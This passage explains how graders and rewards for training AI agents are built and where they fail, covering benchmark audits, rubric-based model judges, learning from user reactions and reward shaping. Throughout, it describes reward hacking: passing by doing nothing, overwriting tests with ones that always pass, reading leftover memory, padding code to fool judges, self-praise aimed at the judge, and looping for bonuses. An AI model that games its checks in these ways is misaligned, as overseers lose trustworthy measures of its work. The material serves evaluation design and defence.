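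Fuzz testing runs the agent's program and a reference program on the same randomly generated inputs and compares the outputs. It needs no handwritten cases, but it catches a wrong program only if some of the inputs make its output differ from the reference's. KernelBench uses this method to test kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. One of its functions subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero, so a kernel that returns zeros without computing anything would pass. End-to-end tests run a whole workflow, such as logging in and placing an order. They cover more behaviour, but a slow machine can make a correct program miss a time limit and fail.

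### A grader for the exchange, draft by draft

Grading Yusuf Rossi's exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat requires a state comparison. A simple first draft of the grader passes any attempt that leaves the order's status as "exchange requested". It therefore passes an agent that exchanged only the keyboard, because it doesn't check which items were exchanged.

The second draft requires the order to show the new keyboard and the new thermostat from the reference solution, so the keyboard-only attempt now fails. But an agent that makes the right exchange and also cancels another of Rossi's orders still passes, because the grader doesn't check the other order.

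The third draft compares the whole database with the reference, as τ-bench does, and so catches the cancelled order. This works as long as only one result is correct. If Rossi would accept either of two keyboards, an agent that picks the one missing from the reference solution fails despite doing nothing wrong. Payment creates the same problem. Cuadron and colleagues found retail tasks that tell the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer has several on file. With two suitable keyboards and two cards, four databases are acceptable, and each further free choice between two options doubles that number.

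The fourth draft therefore replaces the single reference database with rules about how the database may change. The new keyboard and thermostat must each be on a list of acceptable products, the payment method must be one of Rossi's cards, and every other record must be unchanged. In a real shop, the rules would also have to ignore timestamps and log entries, which differ on every run.

| Attempt | Correct result | Draft 1: status | Draft 2: required items | Draft 3: whole database | Draft 4: rules for the change |
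|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges both items | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exchanges only the keyboard | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Exchanges both and cancels another order | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
| Exchanges both, choosing the other acceptable keyboard | Pass | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |

The lists must contain only options that meet all the customer's wishes. If Rossi asks for a white backlight during the conversation, only one keyboard is right, and a grader that accepts both would pass an agent that chose the wrong one.

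The fourth draft still rewards an agent for doing nothing when the right result is an unchanged database. Suppose Rossi asks to swap the keyboard for a second thermostat, which the policy forbids because an exchange must stay within the same product. A good agent looks up the order, explains the rule and leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged. Group-relative training would reinforce both attempts equally. Correcting an answer key can create this problem. Once the $150 certificate is removed from the key for the airline task above, an agent that does nothing passes.

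One remedy is to require an action that shows the agent dealt with the request. In the telecom tasks of τ³-bench, the current version of τ-bench, some faults are impossible to fix. According to *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code, the agent is then expected to transfer the customer to a human, and the grader checks for that action as well as the state of the environment, so an agent that does nothing fails. But an agent that transferred every customer immediately might pass these tasks, so the training set also needs fixable faults that look similar at first. The same pairing would work in the shop. If each forbidden exchange has an almost identical permitted one, the agent cannot pass both by always refusing or always agreeing. It has to read the order and the policy.

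### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of such faults and turned the results into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected the benchmarks that eight major AI developers had used for model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, and added award winners from academic conferences. Of the resulting 78 benchmarks, 25 required multistep reasoning or running commands, and the team chose 17 of these to study. The checklist combines good practice from those benchmarks with published reports of faults, the team's experience building benchmarks, and advice from fields such as software testing. Ten items concern task validity, 20 concern outcome validity and are grouped by type of grader, and 13 concern how developers report results.

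The team then assessed ten open-source benchmarks, awarding one point for each applicable item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the scores as percentages:

| Benchmark | Main grader | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Quality measure | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
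| Cybench | Answer matching | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | Answer matching | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | State and substring | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | State | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | End-to-end tests | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | Query results | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | String, state and model judge | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Fuzz tests | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

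Seven of the ten benchmarks have flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten fall short on reporting. The scores reflect how many items a benchmark meets, but not how much the unmet items affect its results. KernelBench scored zero because it met none of the three items on fuzz testing, yet many of its passing kernels were correct.

τ-bench's full marks for task validity need some explaining, since Zhu and colleagues use its do-nothing problem as their example of a task validity failure. In the scoring they counted that problem under outcome validity, because the expected final state was too trivial. They also credited τ-bench with a verified answer key because its paper describes manual checks. Cuadron and colleagues later found wrong answers in that key, so a point on this item is evidence that someone checked the answers, and not that the answers are right.

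The measured effects were often large. The agent that returns nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent passed only 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that dumps the whole database into its reply passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also satisfies the substring checks.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could reach. The agent needed the password to read the tests, but not to list or overwrite them. It could therefore score 100% without solving a single task by replacing each test with one that always passes, however good the original tests were.

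Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for possible flaws in a sample of kernels generated for KernelBench and write tests to expose them. After checking these tests by hand, they ran them on a published collection of kernels and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Its random inputs had varied the numbers but never the arrays' shape or memory layout. One kernel passed even though some of its threads could read uninitialised memory. KernelBench also ran the reference kernel first, in the same process, so a generated kernel could get the right answer by reading memory the reference had left behind.

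WebArena overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Its substring checks ignored irrelevant extra content, and its model judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". The judge also accepted a travel time that added up to 53 minutes when the right answer was 63.

OSWorld had the opposite error and scored agents too low. Its graders checked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section stopped working after the sites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points, which is the most an agent could lose, since 28% of the tasks were broken.

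### Repairs since the study

Several of these faults now have fixes, though not every copy of a benchmark in use will include them. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the study's code repository, has patches for τ-bench's do-nothing problem and for the OSWorld tasks. The OSWorld patch updates the graders to match the current websites, so changes to those sites could break them again. For SWE-Lancer, the repository's advice is to put the tests in a second password-protected archive inside the first. For KernelBench and WebArena, it has only the steps to reproduce the faults. The team repaired CVE-Bench as part of the study. One repair blocked a shortcut that let agents contact a forbidden server directly, and success rates fell by 10%.

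τ-bench has had the most thorough revision. The original repository now carries a notice that it is outdated, and τ³-bench, which came out in March 2026, includes more than 75 task fixes. According to the τ³-bench documentation, the maintainers based these fixes on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced impossible constraints. Princeton's researchers took a quicker route. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops the 24 faulty airline tasks and keeps the other 26.

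Such revisions can change which tasks look difficult. Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed 28 tasks to fix misaligned tests, outdated software and unsuitable resource limits. Agents then solved the several tasks that no agent had solved before, leaving none unsolved. Some faults remained, and version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks with unreliable or misspecified instructions, environments or graders.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

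Most of these graders check several things, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. Tian and colleagues use the strictest rule. Each of K named criteria gets a value vₖ of 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K

Failing a single criterion makes the reward zero, so success on easy criteria can't make up for failing a necessary one. But passes become rare as criteria are added. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others. With ten criteria, it passes 11% of attempts, and 40% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. With twenty criteria, it passes about 1% of attempts, and 91% of groups contain no pass.

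Tian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that recording which criterion failed partly makes up for it. The record helps people find bad tasks. But it does not help the training algorithm if the algorithm receives only R, because an attempt that misses one criterion gets the same zero as one that misses all ten. Tian and colleagues did not train a model, so their results do not settle the question.

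The simplest form of partial credit is the share of criteria met. Attempts in a group then usually get different scores, so training can change the agent even when no attempt succeeds, but it may reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose the exchange grader gives half a point for each item, and in a group of eight, two attempts exchange only the keyboard and six exchange nothing. The average score is 0.125, so the keyboard-only attempts get an advantage of +0.375. Training makes the premature keyboard exchange more likely, even though that exchange blocks the exchange of the thermostat. All-or-nothing scoring would have given all eight attempts zero and left the agent unchanged.

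The problem can persist after the agent starts to succeed. If one attempt exchanges both items, three exchange only the keyboard, and four exchange nothing, the average reward is 0.3125 and the half-finished exchanges still get +0.1875. Training starts to discourage them only when the group's average rises above 0.5.

Whether to give partial credit therefore depends on whether the customer would rather have the partial result than nothing. If Rossi had asked to change the delivery address on one order and cancel another, doing either correctly would help him, so a point for each would be reasonable. But the two halves of his exchange belong in a single criterion because the policy ties them together.

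Zeng and colleagues use a product for a different reason. Some of their tasks give the agent a software library that is correct but slow and ask for a faster version with unchanged output. The reward for each step of such a task is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of the reference solution. Averaging c and v instead would give half marks to a fast library that returned nonsense. It would also give half marks to an agent that did nothing, since the untouched library already produces correct outputs.

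Both terms are pass-or-fail, so near misses earn nothing. If the reference solution makes the code ten times faster, an agent that makes it 9.9 times faster gets zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. The speedup is a geometric mean over the functions in the step, and any function that has become slower counts as unchanged, so gains in some functions can hide a slowdown in another. To get a denser signal, a designer could keep c as a strict gate and let v rise gradually with the speedup. Wrong outputs and unchanged code would still earn nothing.

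Zeng and colleagues apply the strict rule again to the whole task, so an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's 5 to 15 steps on the same code. The best of nine models succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never solved, although models often passed individual steps. If the whole-task score were the only reward, an agent would have nothing to learn from on most of these tasks, but the benchmark also records a reward for every step, even after an earlier step fails.

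As more criteria enter the reward, the code that combines them becomes harder to follow. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the OpenEnv library of training environments, describes how a reward for code that compiles, passes tests and has decent style turns into a tangle of conditions and improvised weights. OpenEnv instead builds the reward from small reusable parts, which makes it easier to see which criterion produced a score. The designer still has to choose which criteria can compensate for one another and which must be met before the others count.

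There is little direct evidence on whether all-or-nothing scoring or partial credit trains better agents. Zhao and colleagues chose a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. They argue that extra rewards for correct formats or successful tool calls can discourage an agent from experimenting and can be exploited. When evaluating the telecom tasks, they also reported the share of criteria met, which showed progress that the pass rate did not capture. Reinforcement learning raised their 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 23.5% to 33.4%, while the share of criteria met rose from 32.9% to 54.3%. Their ablation experiment removed parts of the method to see what the warm-up stage and the reinforcement learning each contributed, but it did not compare all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit.

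## Grading results that no program can check

Test suites and database comparisons miss some faults because the intended outcome depends on appearance, judgement, or what a particular person wanted. For example, a web page can run without errors even though text covers its buttons, and a reply to a customer can contain every required figure but leave the customer unsure what to do next. For such tasks, developers rely on a model that scores the result against written criteria, a model that tries out the product, or the reactions of the people using it.

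### Rubrics scored by a model judge

A rubric is a list of criteria for a task, usually with a weight for each. The judge reads the attempt and decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for turning these decisions into a reward. Some criteria describe features the result should have and others describe faults it should avoid:

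R = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults absent) / total weight

Yusuf Rossi asks to swap his keyboard for a second thermostat, which the policy forbids. A rubric might give the agent's reply 3 points for explaining the rule, 2 for suggesting an alternative the shop can offer, and 5 for not promising anything the policy rules out. A reply that only explains the rule gets 8/10. One that explains the rule and suggests an alternative, but also promises a forbidden refund, gets 5/10. An empty reply also gets 5/10, because it promises nothing. An agent that does nothing can therefore earn reward from a rubric, just as it can from a database check.

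The judge can credit or penalise only what the rubric mentions. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a model wrote a rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that did so but contained another factual error got full reward.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tested how well a rubric-based judge agrees with people about web pages, using 671 web-development tasks and pages from eight models. Each task had its own checklist, with 25.9 items on average. Of these items, 38% concerned function, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge saw the source code and screenshots and scored each item from 0 to 10.

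Two judge models each ranked the eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905. The reported statistics imply that the first judge ordered 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models as people did and the second ordered 25, a difference of only one pair. Stricter instructions lowered the scores but left the rankings unchanged.

Agreement on single comparisons was much lower. In 15,698 comparisons between two pages, the judges' verdicts matched the human verdicts 34 to 41% of the time, and the judge with the better ranking did worse. Picking a winner at random would match a two-way verdict half the time, so the figures probably count many ties as disagreements.

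The two results are compatible because averaging over many tasks hides a judge's individual errors. Suppose one model's page is better on every task, and a judge picks that page only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge will still almost certainly pick the better model more often across 671 tasks. Group-relative training has no such average within a single group of attempts. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to training, although random errors do partly cancel over many groups.

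Tied scores also weaken the reward signal. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard judge gave two attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. The paper reduces ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. If the model gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the attempt gets 7.4 instead of 7. Using 20 score levels raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Splitting the judgement into three criteria also helped. Together they reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone. These gains are modest, and the successful attempt still failed to score higher in more than a fifth of pairs.

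### Judges that operate the product

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Its examples of bias include favouring long answers, flattery and attempts that claim to be correct. A bias towards length does not cancel out within a group of attempts, because an agent can get more reward by writing more.

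When the Qwen Team trained models on web-page tasks with static judges, which are given only code and screenshots, the models wrote more and more styling and script code, and their scores rose as a result. A screenshot shows one state of the page, so a static judge has to infer from the code whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. Code for a feature that doesn't work can look much like code for one that does, which probably explains why the extra code raised scores.

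The team's interactive judge tries the page out in three stages:

1. A planning model receives the checklist and a description of the page, including its buttons, fields and keyboard controls. It writes the whole list of actions in one go, such as clicking, scrolling, hovering and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out these actions in a live browser and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
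3. A judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist, with the source code alongside.

With this judge, output length stayed stable during training and scores on held-out tasks were higher than with either static judge. Planning all the actions in advance uses fewer resources than letting an agent explore, and it avoids errors that build up from one decision to the next. But the plan cannot adapt if a click has an unexpected result, and it has to test the right features. In a separate test, giving the planner the checklist raised the scores of two models' pages by about 15 points on a rating scale centred on 1500, perhaps because the unguided plans had missed features that worked.

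The team also trained a model to imitate the best of four attempts at each task, as chosen by the interactive judge. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark uses the same kind of judge and repeated runs of one model could differ by up to 30 points. The team reports no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training alone.

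For whole software projects built from a written specification, the team replaced the fixed list of actions with an agent that inspects the code, writes its own tests and gives a score. Early versions of the agent made several errors, all of which inflate the score. They often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in projects that could not start. Some fixed the bugs they were supposed to report. Others ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or argued that a failing test did not matter.

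The team revised the instructions several times to address these habits, and checked each version on 104 projects with up to four attempts apiece, using the original projects' tests as the standard. Over the first four versions, the share of projects where the evaluator picked the best attempt rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. It fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added long lists of prohibited commands and more procedures. Even through the fourth version, the average test score lost through wrong picks stayed at about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

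Filtering training data with this kind of evaluator helped slightly. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that passed the filter scored 23.5 on building projects, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training on all 19,050 unfiltered attempts gave a score of 24.8 but took more compute.

### Corecraft and expert-written rubrics

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that rubric rewards can improve an agent's work. Corecraft, built by the data company Surge AI, simulates customer support at a shop selling computer parts. It has more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together, and the agent has 23 tools.

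Experts wrote both the tasks and the rubrics. A typical criterion is that the reply should point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A model judge checks each criterion, and the training reward is the share of criteria met. In the evaluation, an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, in one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Training with partial credit raised the all-or-nothing pass rate, but they did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

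The model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Several tool calls in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | Single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service in another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

These results are stronger evidence of real improvement than the gain on Corecraft itself. Toolathlon grades by running checks on the outcome, and τ²-bench relies mainly on database comparison, so a model that had only learned to satisfy Corecraft's judge would be unlikely to improve on either. On Toolathlon, the share of tasks solved in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

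It is harder to tell how much the rubrics contributed. Mehta and colleagues credit them along with the variety and realism of the tasks, but did not train on simpler rubrics or synthetic tasks for comparison. They argue that the judge is reliable because each criterion is narrow and factual, but give no measured error rate. They also describe the judge as grading the agent's final response. For a task that changes records, a criterion such as "the agent processed the return" would also need a database check.

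### Users' reactions as a reward

The person who set a task knows what they wanted better than any rubric can describe it, but users rarely give scores. The Qwen Team extracted judgements from users' next messages. The data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. It covers 125,528 attempts, each a conversation of one or more turns. A model labelled each user reply as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's previous turn.

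Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Most people given working code asked for the next thing, but they objected when something was wrong. Of the negative reactions, 57% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21% about misunderstandings, such as when the assistant changed a button in a list but the user had meant the one in a pop-up window.

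The team compared three ways to train on these conversations. The first imitated everything the assistant had written. The second also imitated everything but gave more weight to turns with positive reactions (1.2) and less to those with negative ones (0.8). The third, Span-KTO, can push the model away from bad turns. For each turn with a positive or negative reaction, it computes

r = Σ [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)],

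where π(yₜ) is the probability the current model gives to the t-th piece of the assistant's text, given everything before it, and π₀(yₜ) is the probability under the model before this training. A positive r means that the turn has become more likely. Training raises r relative to a running average for turns users approved of and lowers it for turns they rejected. The model imitates neutral turns as usual.

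| Benchmark | Plain imitation | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Each figure comes from the method's best checkpoint. SWE-bench's tests don't depend on the users' reactions, so the gain there did not come from the labelling model grading its own labels. Weighted imitation scored only one point above plain imitation on SWE-bench, but nearly matched Span-KTO on OctoBench.

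A turn that ends in a complaint can still contain many sound steps. Discarding the rejected turns lowered the average score over three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, and giving them a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%.

This feedback has several biases. Senior engineers in one company are unlike most users and may notice faults that others would miss. The labelling model had instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so its labels don't distinguish users who silently approved the work from those who never checked it. The team reports that 98.9% of users' evaluations were reasonable, but that figure comes from the same labelling model.

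The few positive reactions are also less informative than they seem. In at least four of the eight examples the team published, the user is approving a plan the assistant had not yet carried out, with replies such as "do it". Reinforcing those turns rewards a convincing proposal, whether or not the code later worked.

User reactions also can't score new attempts during training, because nobody has reacted to them yet. The team decided against training a reward model to predict reactions, because a stronger agent would learn to exploit the gap between the predictions and what users want. Its method therefore learns only from past conversations.

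### Combining rubrics with rules

Where a program can check part of a result, the designer has to decide how much weight to give its score relative to the judge's. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), also from the Qwen Team, combines the two to train a simulator that predicts what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's action. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The two scores are weighted nine to one.

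The team describes the rule as an anchor against reward hacking, but at that ratio it offers only weak protection. If the reward is a weighted average, one extra point on each of the five criteria adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while failing the rule subtracts 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. A wrong prediction can therefore score higher than a right one if the judge rates it one point higher on every criterion.

The simulator did learn to praise its own predictions, adding assurances such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field correctly filled in. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Besides the rule, the team used two remedies. They gave the judge only the text marked as the prediction, without the model's reasoning, and had it grade parts with a single correct value by exact match, so praise in those parts didn't raise the score.

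The team had tried simpler rewards first. For one, the judge chose whether the new prediction or one from the untrained model was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choice was unstable when both were plausible. For another, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely made progress because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

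In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun, another Chinese AI company, describes a judge that marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three grades into two reward values, giving "partially satisfied" the same value as one of the other grades. The company reports clearer signals and faster progress towards what experts preferred, but gives no figures.

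Counting a partly met requirement as satisfied or unsatisfied affects what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose two reports differ only in that one half-explains a required limitation and the other omits it. If the half-explanation counts as satisfied, it earns the same reward as a full one, so the agent has no reason to finish it. If it counts as unsatisfied, it earns the same reward as the omission, so the agent gets no credit for starting. Keeping the middle grade avoids both problems, but only if the judge can recognise it reliably.

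For other open-ended tasks, StepFun has a model compare each response with a fixed reference response and penalise excess length, but a gate sets the score to zero if the response contains fabricated citations. A gate is safer than giving the rule a one-tenth share of the score when the rule covers something essential and is rarely wrong. If the rule often fails good responses, a small share does less damage because a gate would give those responses zero.

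### Does a model judge verify anything?

One objection to all these methods is that a model judge gives an opinion of the program instead of running it as a test would, so training rewards whatever gets a good opinion. The reply is that narrow criteria, tied to evidence the judge must find in the attempt, restore most of the reliability. Kwok and colleagues similarly distinguish a judge, which forms an overall opinion, from a verifier, which confirms correctness through more detailed checks.

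The best evidence for the objection comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models not used in training checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit but all three checkers rejected.

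With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the checkers' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the rejected share showed no upward trend but stayed between 15 and 21% on medical questions and between 19 and 28% on science questions.

The types of error support the reply. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it did not state. In the rest, the judge accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the right claim. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind, and requiring the judge to quote the relevant passage should prevent many of the second.

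In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge for web tasks. It writes the rubric before seeing the attempt, so the agent's actions cannot influence the criteria. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's account of what it did. A separate pass looks for side effects that the criteria don't cover, such as an unrequested warranty in the shopping basket.

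This judge agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It passed 1 to 8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement during development to better rubrics. The underlying model may explain part of the lead over the older judges, since the new judge used GPT-5.2 and the others used o4-mini and GPT-4o. The agents tested had not trained against this judge, so the figures don't show how reliable it would be under the kind of training that exposed GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses.

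An agent can also be made to supply evidence as it works. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a data-analysis agent to link each factual claim to a value it has computed, or derive it from earlier claims. A judge found support for 87.6% of the claims in its answers, compared with 78.5% for the best of the ordinary agents tested. But the link shows only where a number came from, so an agent could compute the growth in costs, describe it as growth in revenue, and still have a valid link.

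Narrower criteria do not always produce a better score. In the Qwen Team's tests on whole software projects, under the first three versions of the evaluator's instructions, the share of checklist items passed tracked the real tests better than the evaluator's overall score did, but the overall score did better under the last two, including the best version. Checklist items differ in importance, but a simple share counts them equally, so a project that cannot start can score much like one with a minor fault.

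Grading each criterion reliably also doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they compared answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, which makes the judge harder to exploit and raised a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 7%. But it adds no new criteria, so the agent still isn't penalized for faults the rubric doesn't mention.

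## Rewarding steps without changing the goal

When every attempt in a group fails, a score for the finished result gives the agent nothing to learn from. One remedy is to reward progress along the way. In a good attempt at Yusuf Rossi's exchange, the agent looks up the customer, the order and the two replacement products before it writes anything. A designer might therefore add 0.1 for each successful lookup to the reward of 1 for the correct exchange.

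### Bonuses for progress

A direct attempt makes four lookups and the exchange, and earns 1.4. An agent that repeats one lookup fifteen times and exchanges nothing earns 1.5, and it can keep going. Completing the exchange ends the attempt and stops the bonuses, so if attempts have no length limit, the best policy is to look things up forever. Counting each step's reward 1% less than the one before does not fix this, because endless lookups are still worth 0.1/0.01 = 10, far more than the exchange. With a limit of 30 actions, the best policy includes the exchange, but only as the last action, after the four needed lookups and 25 needless ones, for a total of 3.9.

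The best-known case of this kind is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

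Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent gained reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost none when it turned back, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a numerical example. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

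One defence is to cap the bonus for steps. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent +1 for success, −1 for failure, and a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, with the total bonus capped at 1. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a failed attempt can earn at most 0, so it never earns more than a success. But a successful attempt earns 2.0 with ten such turns and only 1.4 with four, so the agent can still gain by making unnecessary tool calls.

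Another defence is to reward each milestone only once. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that this stops bonuses from accumulating but can still change which attempts score best. For example, a one-time bonus for searching the catalogue would reward a search even when the customer had already supplied the item numbers.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write step rewards for simple simulated worlds. One of the two most common faults in these rewards was "reward flooding", in which bonuses pile up whether or not the agent completes the task. In a world with a lava hazard, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without step rewards and 38.2% with the model's first version, though results varied widely between runs. Step rewards can also make a hard task learnable. In a world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3%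 without step rewards to 97.6% after the model revised its reward using the results of short trial runs.

### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that cannot change the best policy. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one for states closer to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

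F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that makes later rewards count less (γ = 1 means no discounting). The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. Only the two ends survive:

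γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero at the end of an attempt, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total reward of every attempt that starts in s₀. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

The condition at the end matters because the agent influences where an attempt stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first state and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99. The potential therefore has to be zero wherever an attempt stops, including when the agent runs out of steps.

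For the exchange, let γ = 1 and let Φ be 0.1 times the number of these facts the agent has established: who the customer is, what the order contains, which keyboard fits and which thermostat fits. Φ returns to zero when the attempt ends. It also drops to zero after an exchange that omits an item, because the shop's policy then blocks any exchange of the remaining items.

| Step | Both items: Φ afterwards | Reward | Keyboard only: Φ afterwards | Reward |
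|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Retrieve the order | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Find the keyboard | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Look up the keyboard again | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Find the thermostat | 0.4 | +0.1 | (skipped) | |
| Submit the exchange | 0 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

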